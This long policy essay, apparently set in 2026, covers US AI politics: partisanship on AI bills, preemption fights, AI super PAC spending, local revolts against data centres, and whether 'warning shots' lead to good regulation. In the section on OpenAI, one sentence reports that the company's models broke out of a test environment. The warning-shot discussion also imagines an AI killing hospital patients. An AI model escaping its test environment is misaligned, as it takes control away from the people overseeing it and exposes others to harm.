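Jacobson and colleagues studied only enacted laws, partly because these leave the best records of hearings and votes. Their cases therefore can't show how often party conflict kills an AI bill. The same party controlled both chambers in all three states, so a bill could pass even if every member of the other party opposed it. If Republicans had held one chamber in Colorado, the insurance bill would probably have died and been left out of the study. Studying only enacted laws probably makes early AI politics seem more cooperative than it was.

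*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 1,700 individual votes that state legislators cast in 32 final votes on AI bills from 2019 to 2022, including bills that did not become law. At first, the parties were less divided on AI than on other subjects, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall.

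On bills to protect consumers from AI, Parinandi and colleagues estimated a 99.8% chance that a Democrat would vote yes and an 84% chance that a Republican would. They found no consistent party difference on other AI bills, such as those promoting research or economic growth. This supports the idea that how lawmakers define the problem affects whether they divide by party.

But 84% is still very high because bills rarely reach a final vote unless they are likely to pass, so the study misses most of the bills that party conflict stopped earlier. With only 32 votes, a few unusually contentious bills could also account for much of the upward trend.

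Later evidence from the states is mixed. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* examined bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024 and found that Republicans favoured growth and light rules while Democrats favoured safeguards, in line with their usual national positions. But *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) found that 31% of the AI laws enacted by 1 July 2026 had sponsors from both parties, almost the same as the 32% for 2025.

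The two parties were also passing more laws on the same subjects. In 2025, only California and New York, both under Democratic control, had enacted laws on companion chatbots. In the first half of 2026, six Democratic-controlled and eight Republican-controlled states passed such laws or similar ones. Broad bills against discrimination by algorithms almost disappeared, and Colorado cut back the one it had enacted in 2024. Laws on frontier models, however, remained limited to Democratic states.

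President Trump may have contributed to this pattern. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, he said that the federal government should not override those on child safety, which signaled to Republican legislators that the subject was politically safe. But Brennen points out that chatbots would probably have attracted attention anyway.

### Where members of Congress stand

In 2024 a House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. By June 2026 the news outlet NOTUS found that members' views largely followed party lines. Its reporter collected public statements and bills, then labelled members as generally positive towards AI, generally critical or mixed. The reporter usually counted calls for more safeguards as critical and calls for deregulation as positive. The reporter asked every member to check their label, interviewed ten of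 them and received statements from 38 more.

Nearly 70% of the Republicans NOTUS counted were positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15% held the opposite view. NOTUS gave a total of 256 members, about half of Congress, but its party figures of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255.

The reporter acknowledged that the sorting was subjective. An earlier version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but many Democratic offices objected to the word "critical," and the reporter moved some members to the mixed group. The dozen were about 9% of the Democrats in the survey, so the earlier version would have shown nearly 70% of surveyed Democrats as critical. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive.

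The labels also combine members' views of AI with their views on regulating it. A member who wants safety tests for AI and faster permits for power plants could reasonably be labelled either critical or positive. Because Democrats tend to favour more regulation of business, counting support for safeguards as criticism of AI would produce a party gap even if both parties felt the same about the technology. The survey is better evidence that the parties talk differently about AI than that they would vote differently on a particular bill.

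Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that cooperation suffered when Trump chose a "hands-off approach" at the start of the term. A president can make an issue partisan by taking a side, regardless of what a bill says or who testifies about it. None of the four triggers directly covers this effect. Jacobson and colleagues could easily have missed it because they studied years in which no president had made AI a signature policy.

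### Both parties disagree among themselves

Republicans are divided over whether Washington should override state AI laws. Representative Byron Donalds of Florida opposed a blanket federal ban on them, and Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah thought states could show the federal government what good policy looked like (NOTUS, December 2025). Republican strategist Chapin Fay warned party leaders in a memo against "tying ourselves to a historically unpopular tech industry". Republicans' support for state power conflicts with their dislike of regulation in this dispute, so party loyalty alone doesn't determine which side they take.

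Republicans also disagree about children and technology. In March 2026 a Los Angeles court held Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Senator Josh Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant" and wanted Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors, while Representative Kat Cammack of Florida thought people were making too much of it. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* also describes Republican divisions over copyright and data centres.

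Democrats have had to choose between attacking the technology industry and working with it. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported in January that eleven advocacy groups had complained to Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, that the heads of the new Democratic AI commission were too close to big technology companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted to stop construction of AI data centres. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called that "idiocy".

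The commission refused to support the bipartisan June draft by Trahan and Obernolte, saying the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, was also unenthusiastic about the draft, although he supported overriding state laws. He preferred to work with the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

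Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, promised Jeffries a Democratic framework by the end of the year. If party leaders adopt one, members will find it harder to make their own deals with Republicans, but the framework could also settle some quarrels among Democrats.

### Which shocks would divide the parties?

The four triggers suggest that whether an AI milestone or incident unites or divides the parties will depend on the problem politicians connect with it and the remedy they propose.

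| Shock | Likely to win support from both parties | Likely to divide them |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that AI can carry out cyberattacks | Government testing and voluntary reports of flaws | Compulsory licences or a large new regulator |
| Sudden job losses | Training and research on AI's effects | Taxes on automation or limits on layoffs |
| Harm to children from chatbots | Warnings and bans on harmful content | Age checks, privacy and parental control |

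Committee votes from 2026 offer a rough check, though a weak one, because the results were already known.

#### Child safety

Lawmakers agreed on protecting children even more strongly than the triggers suggest. The 22–0 vote was for Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots urge children to harm themselves. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. Their presence may have made the bill harder for either party to oppose.

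Every Republican on the committee voted for criminal penalties, even though these are among the strictest policy tools. As in Colorado, the problem seems to have mattered more than the strictness of the remedy. Opposition came mainly from outside Congress. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* describes objections from civil liberties and privacy groups that the bill's wording was too broad.

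The Senate Commerce Committee was united too. It unanimously backed the CHATBOT Act, by the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz. The committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* presents the bill as a way to put parents in charge instead of "Big Tech". Hagen (2026) reports in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the committee unanimously approved that act in August.

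The main conflict over the August bills was between the House and the Senate. The House version, passed in June, did not require technology companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that senators of both parties criticised it as inadequate. In the states, however, the parties disagreed about age checks and parental oversight, as one would expect from the triggers. Brennen found that Republican-backed chatbot bills were more likely to include strong versions of both.

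Lawmakers responded similarly to deepfakes, another harm with obvious victims. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act, which would require online platforms to remove unauthorised AI imitations of real people (Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026)). The vote was unanimous, according to Siler's *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026).

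#### Cyberattacks

On 25 June, 79 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the House science committee voted unanimously to write CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, into law. The 2021–22 survey would have suggested a party split, because Republican state legislators were much less willing than Democrats to expand government expertise in AI.

The bill would rename the former AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which helps explain why there was no party split. Republicans are more comfortable with strong government when the subject is security. The new name looks like subsystem shopping, which means moving an issue into a policy area where it will get more support, although there is no direct evidence of the motive.

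Sponsors also put off the argument about how much to spend. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, and Obernolte, its Republican author, offered an amendment to raise that to $100 million but withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) lists other bills the committee approved that day, including one for a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems. None of them would require developers to get a licence. The December bill that would require approval before a model's release had no Republican sponsor, which fits the prediction that the parties would split over mandatory rules.

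#### Jobs

At the same meeting, the committee approved bills to expand AI training for workers. Most of the day's bills passed unanimously, though one Republican opposed a bill on teaching schoolchildren about AI. No committee appears to have voted in 2026 on a binding measure against AI job losses, so the prediction that such measures would divide the parties remains untested.

The parties may not divide neatly over AI's economic effects. Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. President Trump did not endorse that plan, but said he would talk with AI companies about giving pieces of them to the American public. The survey of state legislators found only a 12-point party gap on the risks of automating work, much smaller than the gaps on policing and weapons.

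A job-loss shock might slow legislation instead of dividing the parties. Parinandi and colleagues found that states were less likely to propose or adopt AI laws when unemployment was high, perhaps because legislators feared seeming to favour technology over workers. However, the pandemic raised unemployment and disrupted legislative sessions in 2020, which could have produced the same pattern. In some of their models, legislators were also more likely to vote yes on AI bills in bad economic times.

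#### Votes that never happened

Data centre bills have drawn both bipartisan support and partisan conflict. PYMNTS's *House Panel Advances Ratepayer Protection Bill Amid Calls for Stronger Action* (2026) reports that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a bipartisan bill in June to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. A day later, the science committee considered a bill on measuring data centres' use of energy and water. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to add a study of the effects on nearby communities. She didn't offer the amendment because, she said, the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she did.

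The committee then approved the bill with one vote against. Like a study of enacted laws, a count of unanimous and near-unanimous votes can therefore miss disagreement over the most divisive proposals, which chairs can keep from reaching a vote. Members of both parties may support the bills that do reach a vote without agreeing on the proposals that don't.

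## Which coalitions have formed over AI, and what holds them together?

By late 2026, roughly seven groupings were trying to shape American AI policy. Few fit inside one party, and many people belonged to more than one grouping. They disagreed most clearly over federal preemption of state AI laws.

| Grouping | What its members want | View of preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and investors who favour light rules | Fast development under a single national standard | For |
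| Safety advocates and the firms that fund them, mainly Anthropic | Testing, audits and incident reports | Against, unless the federal rules are strong |
| Populists of the right | Protection for children, workers and the powers of states | Against |
| Populists of the left | Curbs on technology companies, billionaires and job losses | Against |
| Unions, child-safety groups and artists | Specific protections for the people they represent | Mostly against |
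| Opponents of local data centres | Lower electricity bills, less water use, local control | Rarely their main concern |
| China hawks | A lasting American lead, and limits on chip sales to China | Divided |

Several of these groups are divided internally. Construction unions want the jobs that data centres bring, while unions of actors and drivers want limits on what AI may replace. China hawks share the developers' goal of staying ahead of China but often oppose Nvidia, which supplies the developers' chips. In 2025 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would have required chipmakers to offer their best chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia fought the requirement, and Congress left it out of the final act.

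### How a ban on state laws lost by 99 to 1

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to the budget bill, which the House passed by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it. To fit the Senate's rules on budget reconciliation, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban so that only states that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

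Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked Senate leaders to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had reason to worry about her state's 2024 law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to spare state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics warned that companies could say this of almost any effective law. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, then proposed deleting the ban. The Senate agreed by 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

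The senators voted together for different reasons. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, explained the result by saying that people want AI but also protection from abuse. He also argued that the AI industry controlled the White House. Republicans such as Blackburn and Josh Hawley talked about children and artists, and others defended the right of states to govern themselves.

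The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the ban, so its opponents needed only four Republicans. Once they had those, nobody gained much by defending an unpopular provision at four in the morning, and even Cruz voted to delete it. The vote is good evidence that the ban had become a liability, but it cannot show how many Republicans would have supported preemption in exchange for real federal rules.

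### The defence bill and the December order

In November 2025, Republican leaders, with President Trump's support, tried again to pass the ban on state AI regulation, this time by adding it to the defence bill. Greene now wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate" AI. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because David Sacks, then his main adviser on it, represented an industry whose interests clashed with those of Trump's voters. Toscano wanted the president to listen to child-safety campaigners, religious Americans and workers instead. Republican leaders gave up on adding the ban in early December.

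Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. He could not cancel state laws himself, so he used the order to pressure states. He told the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome, and he threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. He also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress, which led to the White House framework of March 2026.

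Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, called the order a victory within Trump's coalition for Sacks's allies, who had persuaded the president over the populist right's objections. Leicht did not yet consider it a policy victory, since experts disputed its legality and even its supporters saw it as a stopgap until Congress acted. State legislators could also defy White House pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate contest in June 2026 while attacking AI money in politics, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

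Leicht also explained why Democrats had little reason to bargain. They could probably get any law on offer in 2026 from the next Congress, on better terms and with more of the credit. Meanwhile, they could campaign against Republicans for siding with the industry. This reasoning implied deadlock until the election, which is what happened. It also helps explain why Mythos did not lead to a quick bargain. An alarming milestone raises demand for a law, but a party that expects to gain seats may still prefer to wait.

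The two sides are closer on preemption, or overriding state laws with federal law, than their slogans suggest. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, said it would be "the foundation of anything we do", according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told CNBC that members of both parties disliked "preempting with nothing". Brad Carson, who leads the main pro-regulation campaign group, accepted that preemption would be natural if Washington passed comprehensive rules. Much of the argument is therefore about what companies must accept in exchange for it.

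### Two networks of campaign money

Carson's group, Public First, and its rival, Leading the Future, both spend through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Each group has one arm that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2025 | November 2025 |
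| Raised | About $140 million by August 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million each | Anthropic, $40 million |
| Aim | One national framework | Stronger safeguards, and no override of state laws without them |

Andreessen and Horowitz founded an investment firm with large stakes in technology companies, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Meta and Google concentrated on the states, where Meta was ready to spend $65 million on candidates friendly to AI (Jenkins, 2026). The donor figures for Leading the Future come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), and the other totals come from *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026).

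Public First's money is harder to trace because its parent is a non-profit that does not name its donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its gifts and stipulated that they could not be used on elections. Yet Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the non-profit gave nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026. The non-profit has other donors, so that money need not have come from Anthropic, but a large gift for public education also frees those donors' money for campaigns.

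Employees do not always side with their bosses. Workers at OpenAI and Google gave to Public First's super PAC, as did many at Anthropic. Current and former OpenAI staff also helped fund Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic organisers set up in June to oppose the network that OpenAI's president was financing.

Both networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Fairshake built a very large fund and used it to punish politicians who wanted strict rules and reward allies in both parties. It spent about $200 million around the 2024 elections, according to CNBC, and Congress then passed a stablecoin law that the industry wanted. Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, is a spokesman for both Fairshake and Leading the Future.

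The model depends on voters not caring much about the issue. Few Americans own cryptocurrency, so a candidate who loses the industry's support over it gains little in return. Weigel noted in November 2025 that AI was different because public anger about it was growing in both parties. Vlasto responded by asking whether people would rather the United States or China controlled the technology.

The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, had collected more than 175 of the networks' adverts by August 2026 and found that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue, according to Jenkins. Fortune (2026) reported that adverts paid for by AI and cryptocurrency groups in the Illinois primaries in March mainly promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies. Such adverts may help a candidate win and leave the winner grateful to the sponsor, but they give voters no reason to support the sponsor's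 view of AI, so the winner has no mandate on the subject.

Sometimes the two networks backed the same person. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help Republican congressman Byron Donalds become governor of Florida. Public First also ran adverts for Donalds, and praised his apparent opposition to federal preemption, Leading the Future's main goal.

### The Manhattan primary

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on frontier models, was running in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th Congressional District, a safe seat in Manhattan. The following month Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to agree to weaken the Act, and Leading the Future supported the final version. CNBC reports that the group still opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version.

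The network spent about $8 million against Bores. Reported spending on the other side ranges from $13 million to $19 million, mainly because some counts cover one super PAC and others cover three. On 23 June Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

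The money's effect is hard to determine. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous. That is plausible, but Calvin is on Bores's side, and Bores also received at least $13 million in support. Lasher received $10 million in help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and observers expected him to win anyway. Leicht had predicted months earlier that Bores would probably lose because the field was crowded.

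There was almost no effect on policy, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a pause in data-centre construction. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, suggested to Rogelberg that the real audience was other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them that writing AI rules without the industry would hurt them politically, and Public First wanted to show them that it would win them support. Politicians could draw either lesson from the result.

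### What the money bought in November

After the New York race the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent, so it had not run out of money. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

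In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The table covers the main competitive races, using figures from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), partly from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Lost |
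| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) from Leading the Future in the primary, then $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future, and $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) from Public First | Moskowitz won |
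| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) from Public First, in the primary | Won |

Party explains these results better than money does. Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They won every race in the table except Nebraska's, where the challenger was an independent. In Florida, Public First outspent Leading the Future by more than three to one and still lost, because it had backed the Republican.

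Public First's record in the election was mixed. It lost in Florida, and it spent $960,000 on a primary in Alabama to help a Republican who then lost to the sitting Democrat. Leading the Future spent money in Montana and Florida as well as South Carolina. The filings do not support the claims Hashim (2026) made the morning after the election, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that the safety groups had "won big" and that South Carolina was the only competitive race Leading the Future had entered.

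The networks' own win rates are even weaker evidence that their support changes results. By the end of June, 25 of the 26 candidates whom Leading the Future had supported in completed primaries had won. But if each had a 95% chance of winning without help, about 25 would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found such a "back the winners" strategy in Fairshake's results. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

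Ohio comes closest to a repeated experiment. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million against the Democratic senator Sherrod Brown and claimed credit for his defeat. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, and he won. The comparison suggests that $64 million matters less than whether a party is having a good or bad year. It doesn't prove that the spending was useless, because the opponent and the national mood had changed.

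Campaign money can still influence legislators who never face an attack, and election results can't measure that influence. Before the election, Fairshake's 2024 victories gave members of Congress reason to worry. White and Hashim both expect them to worry less now.

### Neighbours against data centres

Opponents of data centres did far better in the election than either network. Voters sided with them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that the measures were spread over ten states, but 21 were in Ohio. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion site, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

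People join this coalition for practical reasons and do not need to agree about AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. In Texas, the tax break for data centres may be approaching $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, said that rural people resented the tax break because the officials who granted it were closing their schools for lack of money (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

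Politicians of both parties responded. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, campaigned for a pause in construction until the legislature passes rules on water, power, air and property. Abbott had already told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits in September. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews used the industry's support for her opponent against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". The industry had backed that opponent more heavily than any other candidate in a close race.

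It is uncertain how much AI affected votes for Congress. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but only 1% told the polling firm Cygnal that AI was the main reason for their vote. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because people can rate many things as major factors but can name only one main reason. Neither figure shows that AI changed who won.

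Safety advocates would like these voters as allies, but the two groups want different things. A resident who opposes a local data centre gets what they want if the company builds it in the next state, even if it trains a more dangerous model there. Bernie Sanders has tried to join the two causes. In December 2025 he called for a national halt to new data centres so that democracy could catch up with the technology, and by September 2026 he also wanted a ban on superintelligence. He made the first demand almost four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the advances of 2026 did not start his campaign, though they may have widened it.

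### OpenAI asks for rules

OpenAI's change of position is easier to connect to an advance because the company made the connection itself. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and asked the White House in March 2025 to shield AI companies from state laws. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The company also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's chatbots, and screening synthetic DNA orders. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them but reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He pointed to the company's new Astra model and to early signs that AI was speeding up AI research.

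A less flattering reading is that OpenAI wanted rules that suited it. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so its support came too late to strengthen them, and OpenAI gave up little by offering it. It named no federal bill, although several existed, and said only that it expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". It hoped that states would "converge" on common safeguards for Congress to adopt later, and uniform rules would suit a company that sells one product everywhere. Its models had also broken out of a test environment that summer, and an election was eight weeks away. Hashim expects AI companies to keep softening their opposition, because they do not want to upset a Democratic Congress and are preparing for the possibility of a Democratic president.

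Some details do not fit that reading. Lehane proposed exempting startups and covering only a handful of rich laboratories, including OpenAI, whereas Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists suggests that a large company would seek rules that burden its smaller rivals. He also opposed using safety rules to restrict open models, which compete with OpenAI's paid ones. However, OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to a network that had spent $8 million against a sponsor of stricter rules three months earlier.

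The same suspicion applies to Anthropic. It funds the campaign for strong safeguards, but critics found the draft bill it circulated in October weaker than the bills already before Congress. In both cases, the company's position on specific legislation is better evidence of what it wants than its general call for regulation.

### From "do something" to a text

The alliance against preemption has held through every preemption attempt since July 2025. In September 2026 the Institute for Family Studies was still signing letters with consumer and AI safety groups. The alliance's members have only had to agree to reject other people's proposals, which is much easier than agreeing on one of their own. When Cruz and Blackburn tried to write a proposal together, their agreement collapsed within a day over a phrase about burdens.

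Agreement on what a law should say is rarer, but OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's 2026 Act, even though their leaders were paying for opposite sides of the campaign. The Act built on California's law, which the companies already had to obey, so the yearly audit was the main new duty to argue about. Sponsors of federal bills have no such accepted text for the whole country, and they also have to settle what happens to state laws.

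A larger majority could make that easier. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and so need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. He expected a law within the first few months of 2027, with compulsory testing, approval of the most powerful models and limited preemption. But a majority of that size also has to choose among its members' demands. A national pause in data-centre construction would please Sanders and many local campaigners but leave construction unions with less work.

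Leicht expects the window for a compromise to close around late 2027, when presidential candidates start looking for issues that separate them from their own party's leaders. A candidate who plans to campaign on AI has a reason to let a compromise fail before then. In Leicht's account, Republicans such as Hawley and Ron DeSantis could attack Vice President JD Vance over the administration's record on AI, and left-wing Democrats could attack Gavin Newsom, who depends on donors from California's tech industry.

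## Is waiting for a shock a sound way to get good AI law?

Many people who want stricter AI laws expect a "warning shot", an alarming event that does limited harm and persuades governments to act before something worse happens. The events of 2026 suggest that a shock can prompt governments to act even without a disaster, but that they tend to address only what caused the alarm. Whether a shock leads to a good law depends largely on what people prepared beforehand.

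### The case for waiting

A shock can lead Congress to spend some of its scarce time on a subject. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments find it hard to justify rules against dangers that seem abstract and unlikely. After an incident, advocates can ask for a response to something that has already happened, and ideas such as a pause in development may be open to discussion for the first time. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace distrusts this strategy but accepts that some policies need public pressure. Leicht's example in *Seductive Salience* is large-scale redistribution to workers who lose out to AI, which legislators would never agree on without public attention.

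Waiting can also produce better evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once said that much stronger regulation would need more evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail to write rules about it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that on 10 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Amodei called the evidence "undeniable" and asked for mandatory testing by outside experts. Anthropic might gain from such rules, but supporters of waiting would hope to see this kind of change in position.

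Learning from accidents works well in aviation because investigators can usually find out why a plane crashed. When an AI model misbehaves, companies often can't find the exact cause and instead retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of an online companion to a book about superintelligence.

A disaster may not lead to good policy either. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post by writers who want to halt the development of more capable AI, points out that COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

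Some campaigners for a pause argue that people recognize an event as a warning only if they already know what it would mean. If an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment killed patients in several hospitals, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and most people might stop following the story before investigators found the real cause. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because some people will see a warning where others see an easily fixed bug. Others reply that shocks still matter if advocates have prepared for them. ChatGPT set off a burst of policymaking, and people who expect more such bursts can have proposals and contacts ready.

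### Leicht's warnings and the events of 2026

Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay from early 2025, gave several reasons why a shock might not come, or might not help.

#### Progress may bring no shock

If safeguards stop most amateurs from misusing AI, there may be few small harms to alarm anyone. The first serious misuse might then come from a determined group and do enormous damage. Leicht also expected job losses to come gradually, as companies hired slightly fewer people each year.

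A shock came anyway, because the announcement of a new capability was alarming in itself. Leicht has since become less confident that job losses will go unnoticed. In an August 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter and podcast, Leicht said that a few local cases could start a national argument, especially if graduates could not find their first jobs. Politicians already have reasons to blame technology billionaires and would make full use of any example.

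#### Near misses go unnoticed

Leicht thought that a dangerous model caught in testing would make a good presentation slide but rarely a national headline. Mythos is strong evidence against this. There had been no public catastrophe, yet nine days after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that Mythos had added "a layer of dread" to meetings of finance officials already dealing with a war and an energy crisis. The White House issued its order on AI security less than two months after the announcement.

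Officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's word, because major companies with early access to Mythos also warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026). Software companies such as Mozilla also used it to find and fix flaws. A warning that a model had almost helped someone make a pathogen would be harder to check, since few outsiders could safely repeat the test. Mythos also influenced the president much more than Congress, so Leicht may still be right that near misses seldom produce statutes.

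#### AI's part in a harm may emerge too late

It can be hard to tell whether AI contributed to a disaster. A cyberattack that relies on AI can look like the work of skilled people, and scientists can argue for years about where a pandemic began. This problem hardly arose with the main events of 2026, because the developers announced them. Investigators have also recognised AI in some attacks. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, for example, they recognised it by how quickly the attackers changed their code.

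When *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* appeared, it was still unclear whether AI had played a part in the July 2026 cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. The post argues that a biological attack would be harder to trace to AI. The AI company might not have kept the relevant conversations, the attacker could have divided the work among several accounts and models, and the pathogen might show no sign of AI's involvement. Leicht's concern has therefore not been tested in the most important cases.

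People can also blame AI for harm it didn't cause. Leicht told ChinaTalk that companies already blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. A law based on that explanation could fail the workers it was meant to help.

#### The first shock may concern the wrong problem

Leicht worried that the first shock might be about something like deepfakes, which are harmful but reveal little about the dangers of more advanced AI. Mythos drew attention to hacking, a more serious danger that safety advocates had warned about for years, so it was not a distraction in that sense. But it narrowed the government's response, as the June order's focus on hacking shows.

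Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that the same approach would work badly for other dangers. A few weeks' notice may be enough for a company to repair its software, but developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take much longer. A government also cannot recall a dangerous model once anyone can download it, and attackers can remove its safeguards.

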